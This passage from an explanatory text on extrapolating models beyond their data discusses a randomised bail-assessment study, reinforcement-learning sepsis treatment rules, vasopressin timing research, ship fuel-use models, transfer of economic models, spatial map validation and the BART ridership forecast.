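| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
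| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

Four points trigger the flag. A 30-year-old charged with a violent offense, with another charge pending and an earlier theft conviction, has exactly four. Without the pending charge, the same person would have three points and no flag.

The experiment covered 1,891 first arrests that came before a single judge. The researchers computed the assessment in every case but showed it to the judge in only 948, chosen at random. A new violent crime followed in 109 of the 1,891 cases.

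Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without an assessment, the researchers could measure the effect of showing it. But they didn't randomise its contents. For defendants with five points, the records contain outcomes for cases where the judge saw a flag or saw no assessment, but none where the judge saw an assessment without a flag, as would happen under a more lenient rule.

### Limiting the outcomes nobody saw

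To say anything about those missing outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the effect of showing the assessment changes gradually with the number of points:

|τ(a, x) − τ(a, x′)| ≤ λₐ × |x − x′|

Here τ(a, x) is the effect of showing the judge an assessment, rather than nothing, on the probability that a defendant with x points avoids a new violent crime, and a indicates whether the assessment carries a flag. This is King and Zeng's steepness condition, but applied to the effect of the assessment rather than to the crime rate. The crime rate can vary freely with the number of points, since it can be learned from the cases without an assessment.

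To set the limit λₐ, the researchers took the largest difference in estimated effect between neighbouring point totals and multiplied it by a safety factor between 1 and 10. This difference was 1.6 percentage points for assessments without a flag and 43.3 for those with one.

With a factor of 3, the effect of an unflagged assessment can change by at most 4.8 percentage points for each risk point. Its effect on defendants with five points must therefore be within 9.6 percentage points of its effect on those with three, plus an allowance for sampling error. For flagged assessments, the same factor permits a change of 130 percentage points per risk point, which is no restriction. The data therefore narrow the range of possible effects of removing flags from people who have them, but barely narrow it for adding flags to people who don't.

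The limit for unflagged assessments comes entirely from defendants with zero to three points, so applying it to those with four to six, as the researchers do, is itself an extrapolation. The estimated effect of flagged assessments jumps between five and six points. Some of the jump is probably noise, but it is still a reason to be wary of assuming gradual change in that range. The larger safety factors partly address this concern.

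### Choosing the rule with the best worst case

Each candidate rule now has a range of possible results. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule π that maximises

min over m of [ V(π, m) − V(existing rule) ]

where V is average utility and m runs over every pattern of outcomes that fits both the data and the assumptions. This is pessimism with the existing rule as the fallback.

Calculating utility requires assigning a value to each outcome. The researchers count a flag as a harm of 1, because it can lead to detention, and a new violent crime as a harm of u. They leave the choice of u to policymakers and the affected communities, and report results for a range of values. If u is 10, removing a flag is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a new violent crime by less than 10 percentage points.

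Because the existing rule is among the candidates, pessimism guarantees that the chosen rule is at least as good as the existing one, given unlimited data and a true pattern of outcomes that the assumptions allow. If effects change faster than λₐ permits, the guarantee doesn't apply.

With limited data, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability and allows for some loss. With probability at least 1 − α − δ,

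V(existing) − V(chosen) ≤ 6U(K − 1) × [ R + 2√( ln((K − 1)/δ) / n ) ]

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of possible actions, U is the largest absolute utility, and R measures how easily the candidate rules can fit noise. The error rate of the confidence intervals, α, is 20 percent in the main analysis. The analyst picks δ.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With 1,891 cases, two actions, a u of 7 and a δ of 10 percent, the permitted loss is at least 2.9 per case, and the guarantee holds with only 70 percent probability. Removing flags can save at most 1 per case. Formulas of this type are usually very loose, and the real risk is probably much smaller, but the theorem alone wouldn't reassure a county considering the change.

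The guarantee also depends on whose utility the analyst uses. A rule that is "safe" by the policymaker's utility could still leave a defendant facing detention or a neighbour afraid of crime worse off.

### Changes the data did and did not support

The clearest result is that the method raises the threshold for the violence flag from four points to at least six when a new violent crime is weighted up to seven times as heavily as a flag, even with a safety factor of 10. With a safety factor of 3, the method returns to the existing threshold once the crime is weighted 13 times as heavily as a flag. A threshold of six would remove 95 percent of the flags.

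The judge's behaviour helps to explain this. Among defendants with more than four points, seeing the assessment made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail. Yet the assessment had a meaningful effect on violent crime at six points but not at five.

Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in detention. An assault would then be between one-sixth and six times as harmful as a month in detention. These ratios are below seven and would favour the higher threshold. But a flag often harms a defendant much less than a month in jail, so the appropriate ratio may well be larger.

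The researchers also kept the threshold at four and let the points for each risk factor vary. For intermediate cost ratios, the method gave less weight to a violent current charge and to earlier violent convictions. It returned to the existing points at a ratio of 14. This result depends on the assumption that the risk factors' influences on the effect are additive, and the researchers found some evidence that they aren't. When they allowed pairs of factors to interact, the method left the points unchanged. The case for flagging fewer people therefore seems stronger for changing the threshold than for changing the points.

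For the scores that predict missed court dates and new crimes, the data supported no changes. Each score has six levels, and many combinations of defendant characteristics and score level are impossible. A pending charge, for example, adds three points to the new-crime score, which puts a defendant at level 3 at least. The records therefore can't show the effect of giving such a defendant a level of 1 or 2, even if influences are assumed to add up.

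For the choice between recommending a signature bond and recommending cash bail, the problem was instead a shortage of relevant cases. Under the same additive assumption, the data could in principle determine the effect for defendants with middling scores. But only three of the 1,544 cases in this part of the analysis combined a cash-bail recommendation with a new-crime score of 3. Once the researchers allowed for any sampling error, the method almost always kept the existing recommendations. They stress that this isn't evidence that the existing recommendations are good.

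### The AI Clinician and importance weighting

Doctors don't follow a fixed formula, so hospital records usually include similar patients who received different treatments. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used such records to train a reinforcement-learning program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 patients, and every four hours it assigns a patient to one of 750 states before suggesting doses.

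Komorowski and colleagues reported that the program's choices were on average reliably better than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program would have chosen.

Nobody had treated patients by the program's rule, so the team estimated its value with a form of importance weighting. This method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new rule would have done. A patient's weight is the product, over all the decisions in the stay, of

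(probability of the decision under the new rule) / (probability of the decision under doctors' practice)

Suppose doctors made a single decision about whether to give a drug to each of 1,000 patients. They gave it to 2 percent of the 900 who were mildly ill and half of the 100 who were severely ill. A new rule would give it to everyone, so only the outcomes of the 18 mildly ill and 50 severely ill patients who received the drug count when estimating how well the rule would work. Each of the 18 has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, because together they represent all 900 mildly ill patients. Each of the 50 has a weight of 2.

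The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (18 × 50² + 50 × 2²) = 22

One more death among the 18 mild patients would raise the whole group's estimated mortality by 5 percentage points. A rule that gives the drug only to severe patients, which is closer to existing practice, would match 932 of the 1,000 and have an effective sample size of 894.

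The problem gets much worse with a series of decisions. If the new rule always picks one definite treatment, a patient's record counts toward the rule's evaluation only when the doctor agreed with the rule every time. With 13 decisions and a 50 percent chance of agreement on each, one patient in 8,192 matches throughout. Even with 90 percent agreement, only about a quarter do. Patients with short stays, who are not typical, match far more often because fewer decisions have to agree.

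*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 paper, describes the usual remedy, which is to rescale the weights. Rescaling reduces the extreme swings but introduces some bias, and it can't add information about treatments that few patients received.

### How few patients supported the sepsis rules

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how serious this problem is for sepsis. The paper appeared a few months before the AI Clinician study and shares several authors with it, including Komorowski. The researchers trained a similar program on records from the same hospital database and held back the records of 3,855 patients to evaluate it.

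On average, only 25 of those patients had a treatment history that matched the learned rule throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the full histories of only 167 patients, because doctors' choices vary so much.

With so few patients, bad rules can look good. In one analysis, a rule of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to beat every other rule, including the doctors' own practice. The only patients whose care matched this rule were those who had never needed either treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

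Estimates from a learned simulator had the opposite problem. They looked precise but were impossibly high. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, doctors' practice scored about 30 and a rule under which every patient survived would score about 50, but the simulator's estimate for the learned rule was about 70.

They also found that learned rules tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment and many died, so the program selected minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded failures. This is the extrapolation error described earlier, and in intensive care it could kill patients.

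Gottesman and colleagues' results also weaken the finding that mortality is lowest when doctors' doses match a program's. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the same U-shaped curve for their learned rule, for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which produces much of the pattern whatever the rule recommends. This kind of evidence therefore can't show that the AI Clinician's advice is good, although Gottesman and colleagues tested their own program and so didn't prove that the advice is bad.

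After the 2018 study, the team planned to try the AI Clinician in UK hospitals, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. A later protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes a plan to check the software's reliability in four intensive-care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* describes a bedside feasibility study with 64 patients, in preparation for a large randomised trial. Neither study's design can show whether patients do better with the software.

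### Vasopressin in records and in a trial

Patients whose blood pressure falls dangerously low during sepsis usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to learn a rule for this decision from the records of 3,608 patients in California, then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

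The rule was far from existing practice. It would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods, or when they gave every component of the program's reward the same weight. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the records lacked information on important influences on survival, such as whether the antibiotics suited the infection. They also object that the simple rules used for comparison started vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest.

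HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) describes a randomised trial of vasopressin timing in 3,959 patients, which reported its results in October 2026. Hospitals followed a strategy of adding vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After 28 days, 31.8 percent of patients had died under the lower threshold and 33.0 percent under the higher one, which was not evidence of a benefit from starting earlier. The lead investigator, quoted in Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia*, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

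The trial didn't test Kalimouttou and colleagues' rule, which considers each patient's condition and not just one dose. It also produced a smaller change in treatment. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68 percent received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43 percent under the late one. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality from 33 percent to 28.5 percent, but a smaller change in treatment should have a smaller effect. The trial's difference also has a margin of error of at least about 3 percentage points either way. So the trial makes a large benefit from earlier vasopressin less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the program can identify patients who would gain from it.

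Other studies of hospital records have reached different results. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* organised its records to imitate a trial and found a benefit from early vasopressin. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, used a similar design and found no clear effect on mortality. They first removed 620 of their 3,035 patients because those patients were almost certain either to receive one of the treatments or not to receive it. That kept the comparison within the data, but the results don't apply to the removed patients.

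### Hidden differences between patients and between defendants

Even with good overlap, people who received different decisions may differ in ways that affect their outcomes. In Zhang and colleagues' main database, 54 percent of patients who received early vasopressin died in hospital, compared with 38 percent of those who received norepinephrine alone, but the vasopressin group was already much sicker. Adjusting for 24 recorded characteristics shrank the difference to 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from −7.8 to 5.5. Adjustment can't remove the influence of anything a doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

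Bail records have the same weakness. A judge might release one of two defendants with identical files because his employer came to court to vouch for him. If he then stays out of trouble, an analyst may attribute this to his release and recommend release for others who have no such support. Most bail data are not randomised, but the Dane County experiment avoided this problem when measuring the effect of showing the judge the assessment, because chance determined the cases in which the judge saw it.

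Researchers often report an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the decision and the outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for Kalimouttou and colleagues' result was 1.46, so a factor that raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46 percent could account for the whole association, if it worked in the right direction. Antibiotic use, for which information was missing, could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

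A high E-value isn't sufficient either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used data on 44,894 patients in a Korean registry to train programs to choose drugs after a stroke. Importance weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 94 patients, or 0.21 percent of the total. Rhee therefore instead used a method that fits a model of each rule's long-run value and relies on that model where the doctors' decisions don't match the rule.

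On one measure of success, the program seemed to beat doctors by 0.0101, with an E-value of 18. But that measure depended heavily on how ill patients were when they arrived. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted by each patient's initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, which is too little to explain a fall of three-quarters.

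Gottesman and colleagues recommend that analysts consider only treatments that doctors have used on similar patients, and only rules fairly close to existing practice. Records can then help identify which existing decisions work best, but not an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. A randomised trial removes the hidden differences, but it too provides evidence only about the options it includes. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* explains that both dose thresholds came from within the range of usual practice, so the trial offers little direct evidence about giving vasopressin to 87 percent of patients.

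## Tests on data held back from the model

Court and hospital records don't contain the outcomes of decisions that nobody made, so an analyst can't use them to check predictions about those decisions. The analyst can instead hold back every record from one part of the data, such as the highest levies or the largest ships, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions for the missing part with what happened. The model has to extrapolate, but the analyst knows the true outcomes. If distance from the training data is a useful guide to extrapolation risk, errors should grow with that distance.

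Such a test is harder to pass than the usual one on randomly chosen records, but it still can't check predictions beyond the range of the records. Suppose landfill waste follows model B, the slightly curved one. An analyst fits a straight line to levies of 0 to 5 euros and uses it to predict waste at a levy of 10. The line seems to pass because it misses by about 0.5 on average, no more than the usual scatter in a single record. Yet even a line fitted to all the levies up to 10 would miss by about 20 at a levy of 50. If waste instead follows model C, which stops falling at a levy of 10, the line passes the test perfectly but misses by 80 at a levy of 50.

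### Predicting how much fuel ships burn

Kasahara, Peters and Xu ran an unusually thorough set of these tests on a policy question in *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026). International shipping emitted 740 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018, about 2 percent of the world total, and the main way to cut this quickly is for ships to sail more slowly. Fuel levies and efficiency rules work largely by making ships slow down, so estimating their benefits requires a model of fuel use at speeds that ships don't currently choose.

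The researchers matched ships' hourly position reports from 2019 to 2021 to the yearly fuel consumption that the ships reported under European Union rules. They kept a ship's record for a year only if its tracked and reported distances agreed to within 500 nautical miles. This left 2,443 ship-years for dry bulk carriers, which transport loose cargo such as coal and ore, and 1,036 for container ships. The results below are for dry bulk carriers unless stated otherwise.

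Shipping is a good test case because physics provides an expected answer. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping emissions, uses a formula in which main-engine power is proportional to

(draft / reference draft)^0.66 × (speed / reference speed)³

A ship's draft is its depth below the waterline. A ship that slows by 10 percent needs 27 percent less power but takes 11 percent longer to cover the same distance, so its main engine delivers 19 percent less energy over the voyage. The full calculation also accounts for engine efficiency, which is highest at 78 percent of rated power, and adds the fuel for smaller engines and the boiler.

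Kasahara and colleagues compared four families of models:

- the engineering calculation, with the IMO's own numbers
- structural regressions, which keep the form of the engineering equation but estimate its coefficients from the fuel reports
- hybrids, which combine an engineering calculation or a structural regression with a machine-learning correction
- pure machine learning, including a copy of the model that the OECD used for its shipping emissions database until 2025

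### Accurate totals, opposite advice

In the easiest test, the researchers trained the models on data from 2019 and 2020 and used them to predict fuel use in 2021. The engineering calculation overestimated total fuel use by 6.5 percent, while every estimated model came within a few percent. Errors for individual ships can cancel out in a total, but pure machine learning also had the smallest errors for individual ships, so an analyst who relied on this test alone could easily have chosen it.

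They then changed every ship's speed at sea by the same percentage, ranging from 20 percent slower to 10 percent faster, kept distances fixed, and recalculated every input that depends on speed. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use, and some versions of the OECD model predicted that faster ships would burn less fuel.

The structural regression also lost most of its response to speed when the researchers fitted all its coefficients to the data. The efficiency curve fell so steeply that predicted fuel use per hour became nearly proportional to speed rather than to speed cubed. Because a slower ship takes longer to cover each mile, predicted fuel use per mile then hardly depended on speed. Forcing the curve to be level at 78 percent of rated power, as in the engineering formula, restored the response.

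These differences matter in a cost-benefit calculation. Kasahara and colleagues valued fuel at $600 a tonne, carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, and each day at sea at 0.6 percent of the cargo's value, with cargo worth $100 a tonne. Burning a tonne of fuel emits 3.114 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each tonne saved is worth about $1,190. For a ship with a capacity of 67,000 tonnes, about the average in the data, an extra day at sea costs about $40,000. Slower sailing therefore pays only if it saves at least 34 tonnes of fuel for each day it adds.

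The engineering calculation and the constrained structural regression predicted that cutting speeds by 5 or 10 percent would be worthwhile. The pure machine-learning models predicted a large loss from the same cuts and a gain from speeding up. The unrestricted structural regression made the same predictions, although its total for 2021 was among the most accurate.

### Unfamiliar ships

No outcomes exist for the altered speeds, so the researchers tested the models on ships held back from training, whose outcomes were known. They divided the ships into quarters by size, trained each model on three, and predicted outcomes for the remaining quarter, which held either the smallest or the largest ships. They did the same for yearly distance sailed and for speed.

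Tree-based machine learning models tended to overpredict fuel use for the smallest ships and underpredict it for the largest. Structural models did better because physics determines how their predictions change with ship size. The results for distance were similar, except that the OECD model did well because it predicts fuel per mile and multiplies by distance.

In the hardest test with known outcomes, the researchers trained models on either container ships or dry bulk carriers and used them to predict the other type. Container ships are faster and have different hulls and engines. More flexible models generally had larger errors. Versions of the engineering calculation with just two estimated numbers came within a few percent, whichever type they were trained on. Pure machine learning models did worst, and the tree-based ones missed by large margins.

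### How well distance predicted the errors

Kasahara and colleagues also calculated each ship's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, using each model's own inputs. They counted a ship as far away if its distance exceeded the 95th percentile among the training records, so about 5 percent of ordinary ships would count as far away. The table gives the share of ships counted as far away in each test.

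| Ships predicted | Constrained structural | Unrestricted structural | Machine learning with physics-based inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest quarter | 2% | 2% | 45% |
| Quarter with the longest yearly distance | 86% | 91% | 13% |
| Fastest quarter | 10% | 25% | 3% |
| All ships, 20 percent slower | 11% | 23% | 10% |
| All ships, 10 percent faster | 22% | 21% | 5% |

The diagnostic gave a useful warning for the largest ships. Nearly half of them were far from the training data on the machine-learning model's inputs, but almost none were far from it on the structural models' inputs and, as this suggested, the structural models tended to predict these ships better.

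For ships that sailed the longest distances, the warning was misleading. The structural models again tended to do better than tree-based machine learning, even though most of these ships were far outside their training data. A likely reason is that a structural model adds up fuel use hour by hour. A busy ship looks unusual because the model's inputs grow with time at sea. But fuel use grows in the same way, so the prediction can still be accurate.

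The altered speeds are the most worrying case for anyone using distance as a safety check. Measured on the machine-learning model's inputs, the slower and faster ships were almost as close to the training data as the real ones, yet the model's predictions barely changed with speed. Many of the inputs, such as a ship's size and age, stay the same when its speed changes, which probably hides the change.

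Overall, the researchers found little correspondence between the tree-based models' errors and either of two distance statistics. The distance diagnostic did work for the largest departure from the training data, when they trained on one type of ship and predicted the other. On the machine-learning inputs, 90 to 100 percent of the new ships were far from the training data, and pure machine learning failed badly.

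### Why the response to speed was flat

Predictions from tree-based models level off outside the range of their training data, which could explain the flat response. To check, Kasahara and colleagues replaced the reported fuel use with the engineering calculation's own output, so that they knew the correct response exactly. Linear machine-learning models then recovered it perfectly. Tree-based models fell short towards the ends of the speed range, but by far too little to explain the flat response in the real data, so extrapolation was only part of the problem.

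Errors in the data didn't explain it either. Correcting ship speeds for ocean currents changed almost nothing. The researchers also simulated hidden differences between ships, such as fouled hulls, with a standard deviation of 15 percent. These differences changed the estimated response only if operators chose their speeds in reaction to them. The reaction also had to be about four times as strong as the evidence on fuel prices suggests, and it produced a different pattern of errors from the one in the real data.

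The engineering benchmark may also be too steep. Nobody observed the same ships at the altered speeds, so the benchmark is a calculation. The estimated coefficients reject the constraint that restores the expected response. After a rough correction for waves, the constrained regression's response to slower sailing is also about a third as large. Kasahara and colleagues cite an earlier study of tankers, which found that fuel use rises with the cube of speed near a ship's design speed but less steeply at the speeds ships usually sail.

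The held-back quarters provide some evidence from real fuel reports. Among dry bulk carriers, models tied to the engineering formula predicted poorly for both the slowest and the fastest ships, while physics-based machine learning and the unrestricted regression were considerably more accurate. Among container ships, models tied to the formula stayed within about 10 percent, but the unrestricted regression underpredicted fuel use for the fastest ships.

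This comparison doesn't settle the question, because ships that sail fast may differ from slow ones in ways nobody recorded. Slowing down a particular ship could therefore have a different effect than the comparison suggests. The cost-benefit result doesn't prove that slower sailing pays, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the policy. They do show that models with similar accuracy in the usual test can lead to opposite recommendations.

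### Hybrids that keep a theoretical response

An analyst who trusts the theory about speed but not its predicted totals can combine it with machine learning. In one of Kasahara and colleagues' hybrids,

fuel use = engineering calculation × correction

The machine-learning part estimates the correction from inputs such as ship size and distance, but not from speed or anything derived from it. Suppose the engineering calculation gives 1,000 tonnes at the current speed and 850 at a lower one. If the correction for that ship is 0.94, the hybrid gives 940 and 799. The fall is 15 percent in both cases because the hybrid multiplies both tonnages by the same correction. A second type of hybrid adds the correction to a structural regression, so it preserves the change in tonnes instead.

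The correction has to exclude all speed-related inputs. When the researchers let it use such inputs, it partly relearned the relationship between speed and fuel, and the response weakened.

This design keeps the theoretical response even if the theory is wrong. It also assumes that the correction still applies at the new speed, which nobody can check with the existing data. No hybrid predicted the 2021 totals more accurately than the structural model it was built on. The two models that came closest to both the reported totals and the expected response used no machine learning. They were the engineering calculation multiplied by a single estimated number, and the constrained regression without a constant term.

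The same approach could work for a landfill levy, with machine learning estimating the differences between cities and theory determining the response to the levy. But economics has no equivalent of the cube law for predicting that response.

*Teaching Economics to the Machines* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser combination, which trains a neural network first on data simulated from an economic model and then on real data. The resulting network priced financial options substantially better than both the economic model and a network trained only on real data. But the second round of training can change any response the network learned in the first, so this method offers no guarantee like that of the ship hybrids.

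### How economic models carry over to new groups

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared theory and machine learning on a simpler human decision. Researchers had asked people what guaranteed sum of money they would value as much as a given lottery ticket. The data covered 44 groups of people from 14 published papers, averaging about 2,750 answers per group.

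The economic models were expected utility, which allows for dislike of risk, and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to misjudge probabilities. The "black boxes" were a random forest and a kernel regression, which relies mostly on similar past cases. In 38 of the 44 groups, each black box predicted held-back answers from the group it was trained on better than the economic models did. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

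Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one group and predicted another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. They call the error on the new group the transfer error. For each model, they reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors. If a new group comes from the same source as the existing ones, the range will contain its transfer error with a probability of at least

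0.90 × (44 − 1)/(44 + 1) = 86 percent

The error ranges for the economic models and the black boxes overlapped, but the upper ends for the black boxes were about twice as high. So a black box often did well in a new group, but when it did badly, its errors were much larger.

The researchers checked whether the black boxes did worse because they had learned quirks of their training groups. Across 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had valued the same 28 lotteries, the difference between the models' errors disappeared. When each model instead trained on one lottery and predicted another, the economic models' advantage was larger than in the main test. The black boxes therefore matched the economic models on new people but did worse on new lotteries, and predicting for new lotteries is much closer to predicting the effects of a new policy.

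An example of theirs shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and both an expected utility model and a decision tree are fitted to this valuation. The next lottery pays $20 with 10 percent probability and $10 otherwise. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery pays at least $10. The expected utility model predicts just under $11, because it contains a rule that relates one lottery to another.

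The black boxes did worse in new groups when the researchers chose their settings by testing within a group than when they kept the software's default settings. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between the black boxes and the economic models.

The guarantee is of limited use for a policy unlike any in the past, because such a policy doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues extend it to cases where any given kind of group may be up to Γ times more or less likely in the new source than in the old. The probability that the transfer error stays below the upper limit is then at least

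0.95 × (44 − 1)/(44 + Γ²)

This is 91 percent when Γ is 1, 77 percent when Γ is 3 and 28 percent when Γ is 10, even though the upper limit also rises with Γ. No value of Γ is large enough to cover a policy outside the support, because such a policy had no chance of appearing in the old data.

Valuing lotteries is also very different from making public policy. But Andrews and colleagues cite a 2019 study of cash payments to poor families, in which structural models led to better policy recommendations for new places than black-box models.

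Simplicity and readability alone don't make a model accurate in new settings. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, fitted interpretable behavioural models to the choices of language models in several settings, then tested them in a setting they had held back. Across seven standard economic decision problems, the behavioural models lost substantial accuracy there. Simplicity probably helps only when a model captures how the decisions are made.

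### Whether maps are less accurate in unfamiliar places

Simulated maps offer the most direct test of whether distance from the training data predicts error, because researchers know the true value everywhere. In each of 972 simulated tasks, Meyer and Pebesma calculated an invented environmental variable from European climate data, trained a random forest on 25 to 100 sample points, and predicted the variable across the rest of the continent. Errors inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error on average, while errors outside it were much larger.

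In one example with 50 sample points, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. Across the whole map, the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the true error. Disagreement between the trees in the forest had a quite different pattern from the error.

The index was much less useful for ranking predictions inside the area. Meyer and Pebesma used the cross-validation results to convert each value of the index into an expected error. Across the simulations, these expected errors explained on average only 21 percent of the variation in the true error. An analyst can therefore use the index to identify places where the measured error no longer applies, but it is less reliable for choosing between two places inside the area.

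These simulations also favour the index because the invented variable depended only on climate measurements that the model could use, so missing data caused most of the errors. With real data, important influences may be absent from the model, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship. They add that a prediction far from the data isn't necessarily wrong.

### Choosing which records to hold back

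The choice of held-back records can greatly change a model's apparent accuracy. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a model of forest biomass in central Africa that explained between 14 and 53 percent of the variation, depending on how the researchers split the data.

In *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) give the example of mapping plant species across South America from clusters of survey plots. Holding back plots at random would mainly test predictions for places close to a survey, whereas the map mostly covers places far from any. They instead choose groups of plots so that the distances between held-back and training plots resemble those between the places on the map and the survey plots.

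Linnenbrink and colleagues compared three ways of splitting the data in 100 runs of a simulation of Amazon forest biomass. Random splits made the model look more accurate than it was when the sample points were clustered. Holding back whole blocks of land made it look less accurate than it was when the points were spread at random. The third method chose splits so that test points were about as far from the training data as the places where the model would make predictions. It gave reliable estimates in both situations.

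When the researchers took all their samples from one region and predicted another, every method of splitting the data overestimated the model's accuracy, including the one that matched distances. This happened because the sampled region didn't contain forest that differed enough from the rest. The estimates were closer to the true accuracy when the researchers limited predictions to the area of applicability, but this left part of the map without predictions.

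A government considering a levy of 50 euros has the same problem. Its records stop at 10 euros, so it can't hold back a levy that is 40 euros from the rest, and the error it measures is likely to be too low. A large distance from the data is therefore a sign that the measured error may not apply. Predictions close to the data can also be unreliable, and Meyer and Pebesma call their area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions but not a guarantee of them. When Kasahara and colleagues slowed every ship by 10 percent, 94 percent of the ships still counted as close to the data on the machine-learning model's inputs, but the model's forecast of their fuel use was far from the engineering benchmark.

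## Forecasts compared with policies that were later tried

Held-back records can test a model only within the range of past experience. The real test of a forecast for an untried measure is to adopt the measure and compare the results with the forecast. Researchers have published few such comparisons, and the most famous success is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests.

### San Francisco's new trains

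In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway, was under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that it would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. The economist Daniel McFadden wanted to know whether a model of individual choices could predict demand for a kind of transport that local commuters had never used. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden 2002) reports that the model's forecast was 6.3 percent and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

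The model gives each way of travelling a score V. This is a weighted sum of cost, riding time, walking time and other characteristics, plus a constant for everything the researchers didn't measure. The probability that a worker chooses option i is

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / Σ e^(Vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options open to that worker. The weights came from 771 workers surveyed before the trains ran, who drove alone, shared a car or took a bus. To include BART, the researchers worked out its scores and added the new terms to the sum.

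How far BART was from the data depends on how one describes it. No record contained a train journey, so BART was outside the support as a type of transport, but its travel times and costs probably resembled those of a fast bus. The forecast relied on describing BART by time and cost, and it assumed that a trip beginning with a walk to a BART station had the same constant as one beginning with a walk to a bus stop.

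*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) compared the model's predictions with the choices of about 635 workers surveyed after BART opened. The last two columns leave out the option of walking to BART.

| Share of workers (%) | Forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
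| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The full forecast was that 12.3 percent of workers would ride BART, which is closer to the official forecast of 15 percent than to the actual share of 6.8 percent. The model predicted that 7.5 percent of workers would walk to a station, but only four people in the sample did.

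Train then removed those four people and that option and recalculated the shares. McFadden's published figures match these recalculated shares to one decimal place for every type of transport. The famous 6.3 percent therefore seems to leave out the part of the forecast that failed, and nobody could have known which part to leave out until the trains were running. McFadden admits that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

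Train considered whether a known weakness of the formula had caused the error. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the formula predicts that a third will choose each, although the blue bus gives drivers no new reason to stop driving. But two models that avoid this problem still overpredicted public transport use by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original. Train tentatively concluded that the borrowed constant was wrong because walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback that walking to a bus didn't have.

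Some of the inputs were also wrong. The team had estimated walking times to bus stops from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines that did not yet exist, which made buses look more convenient than they were. A forecast for a new policy often depends on forecasts of other conditions, and errors in those can look like errors in the model.

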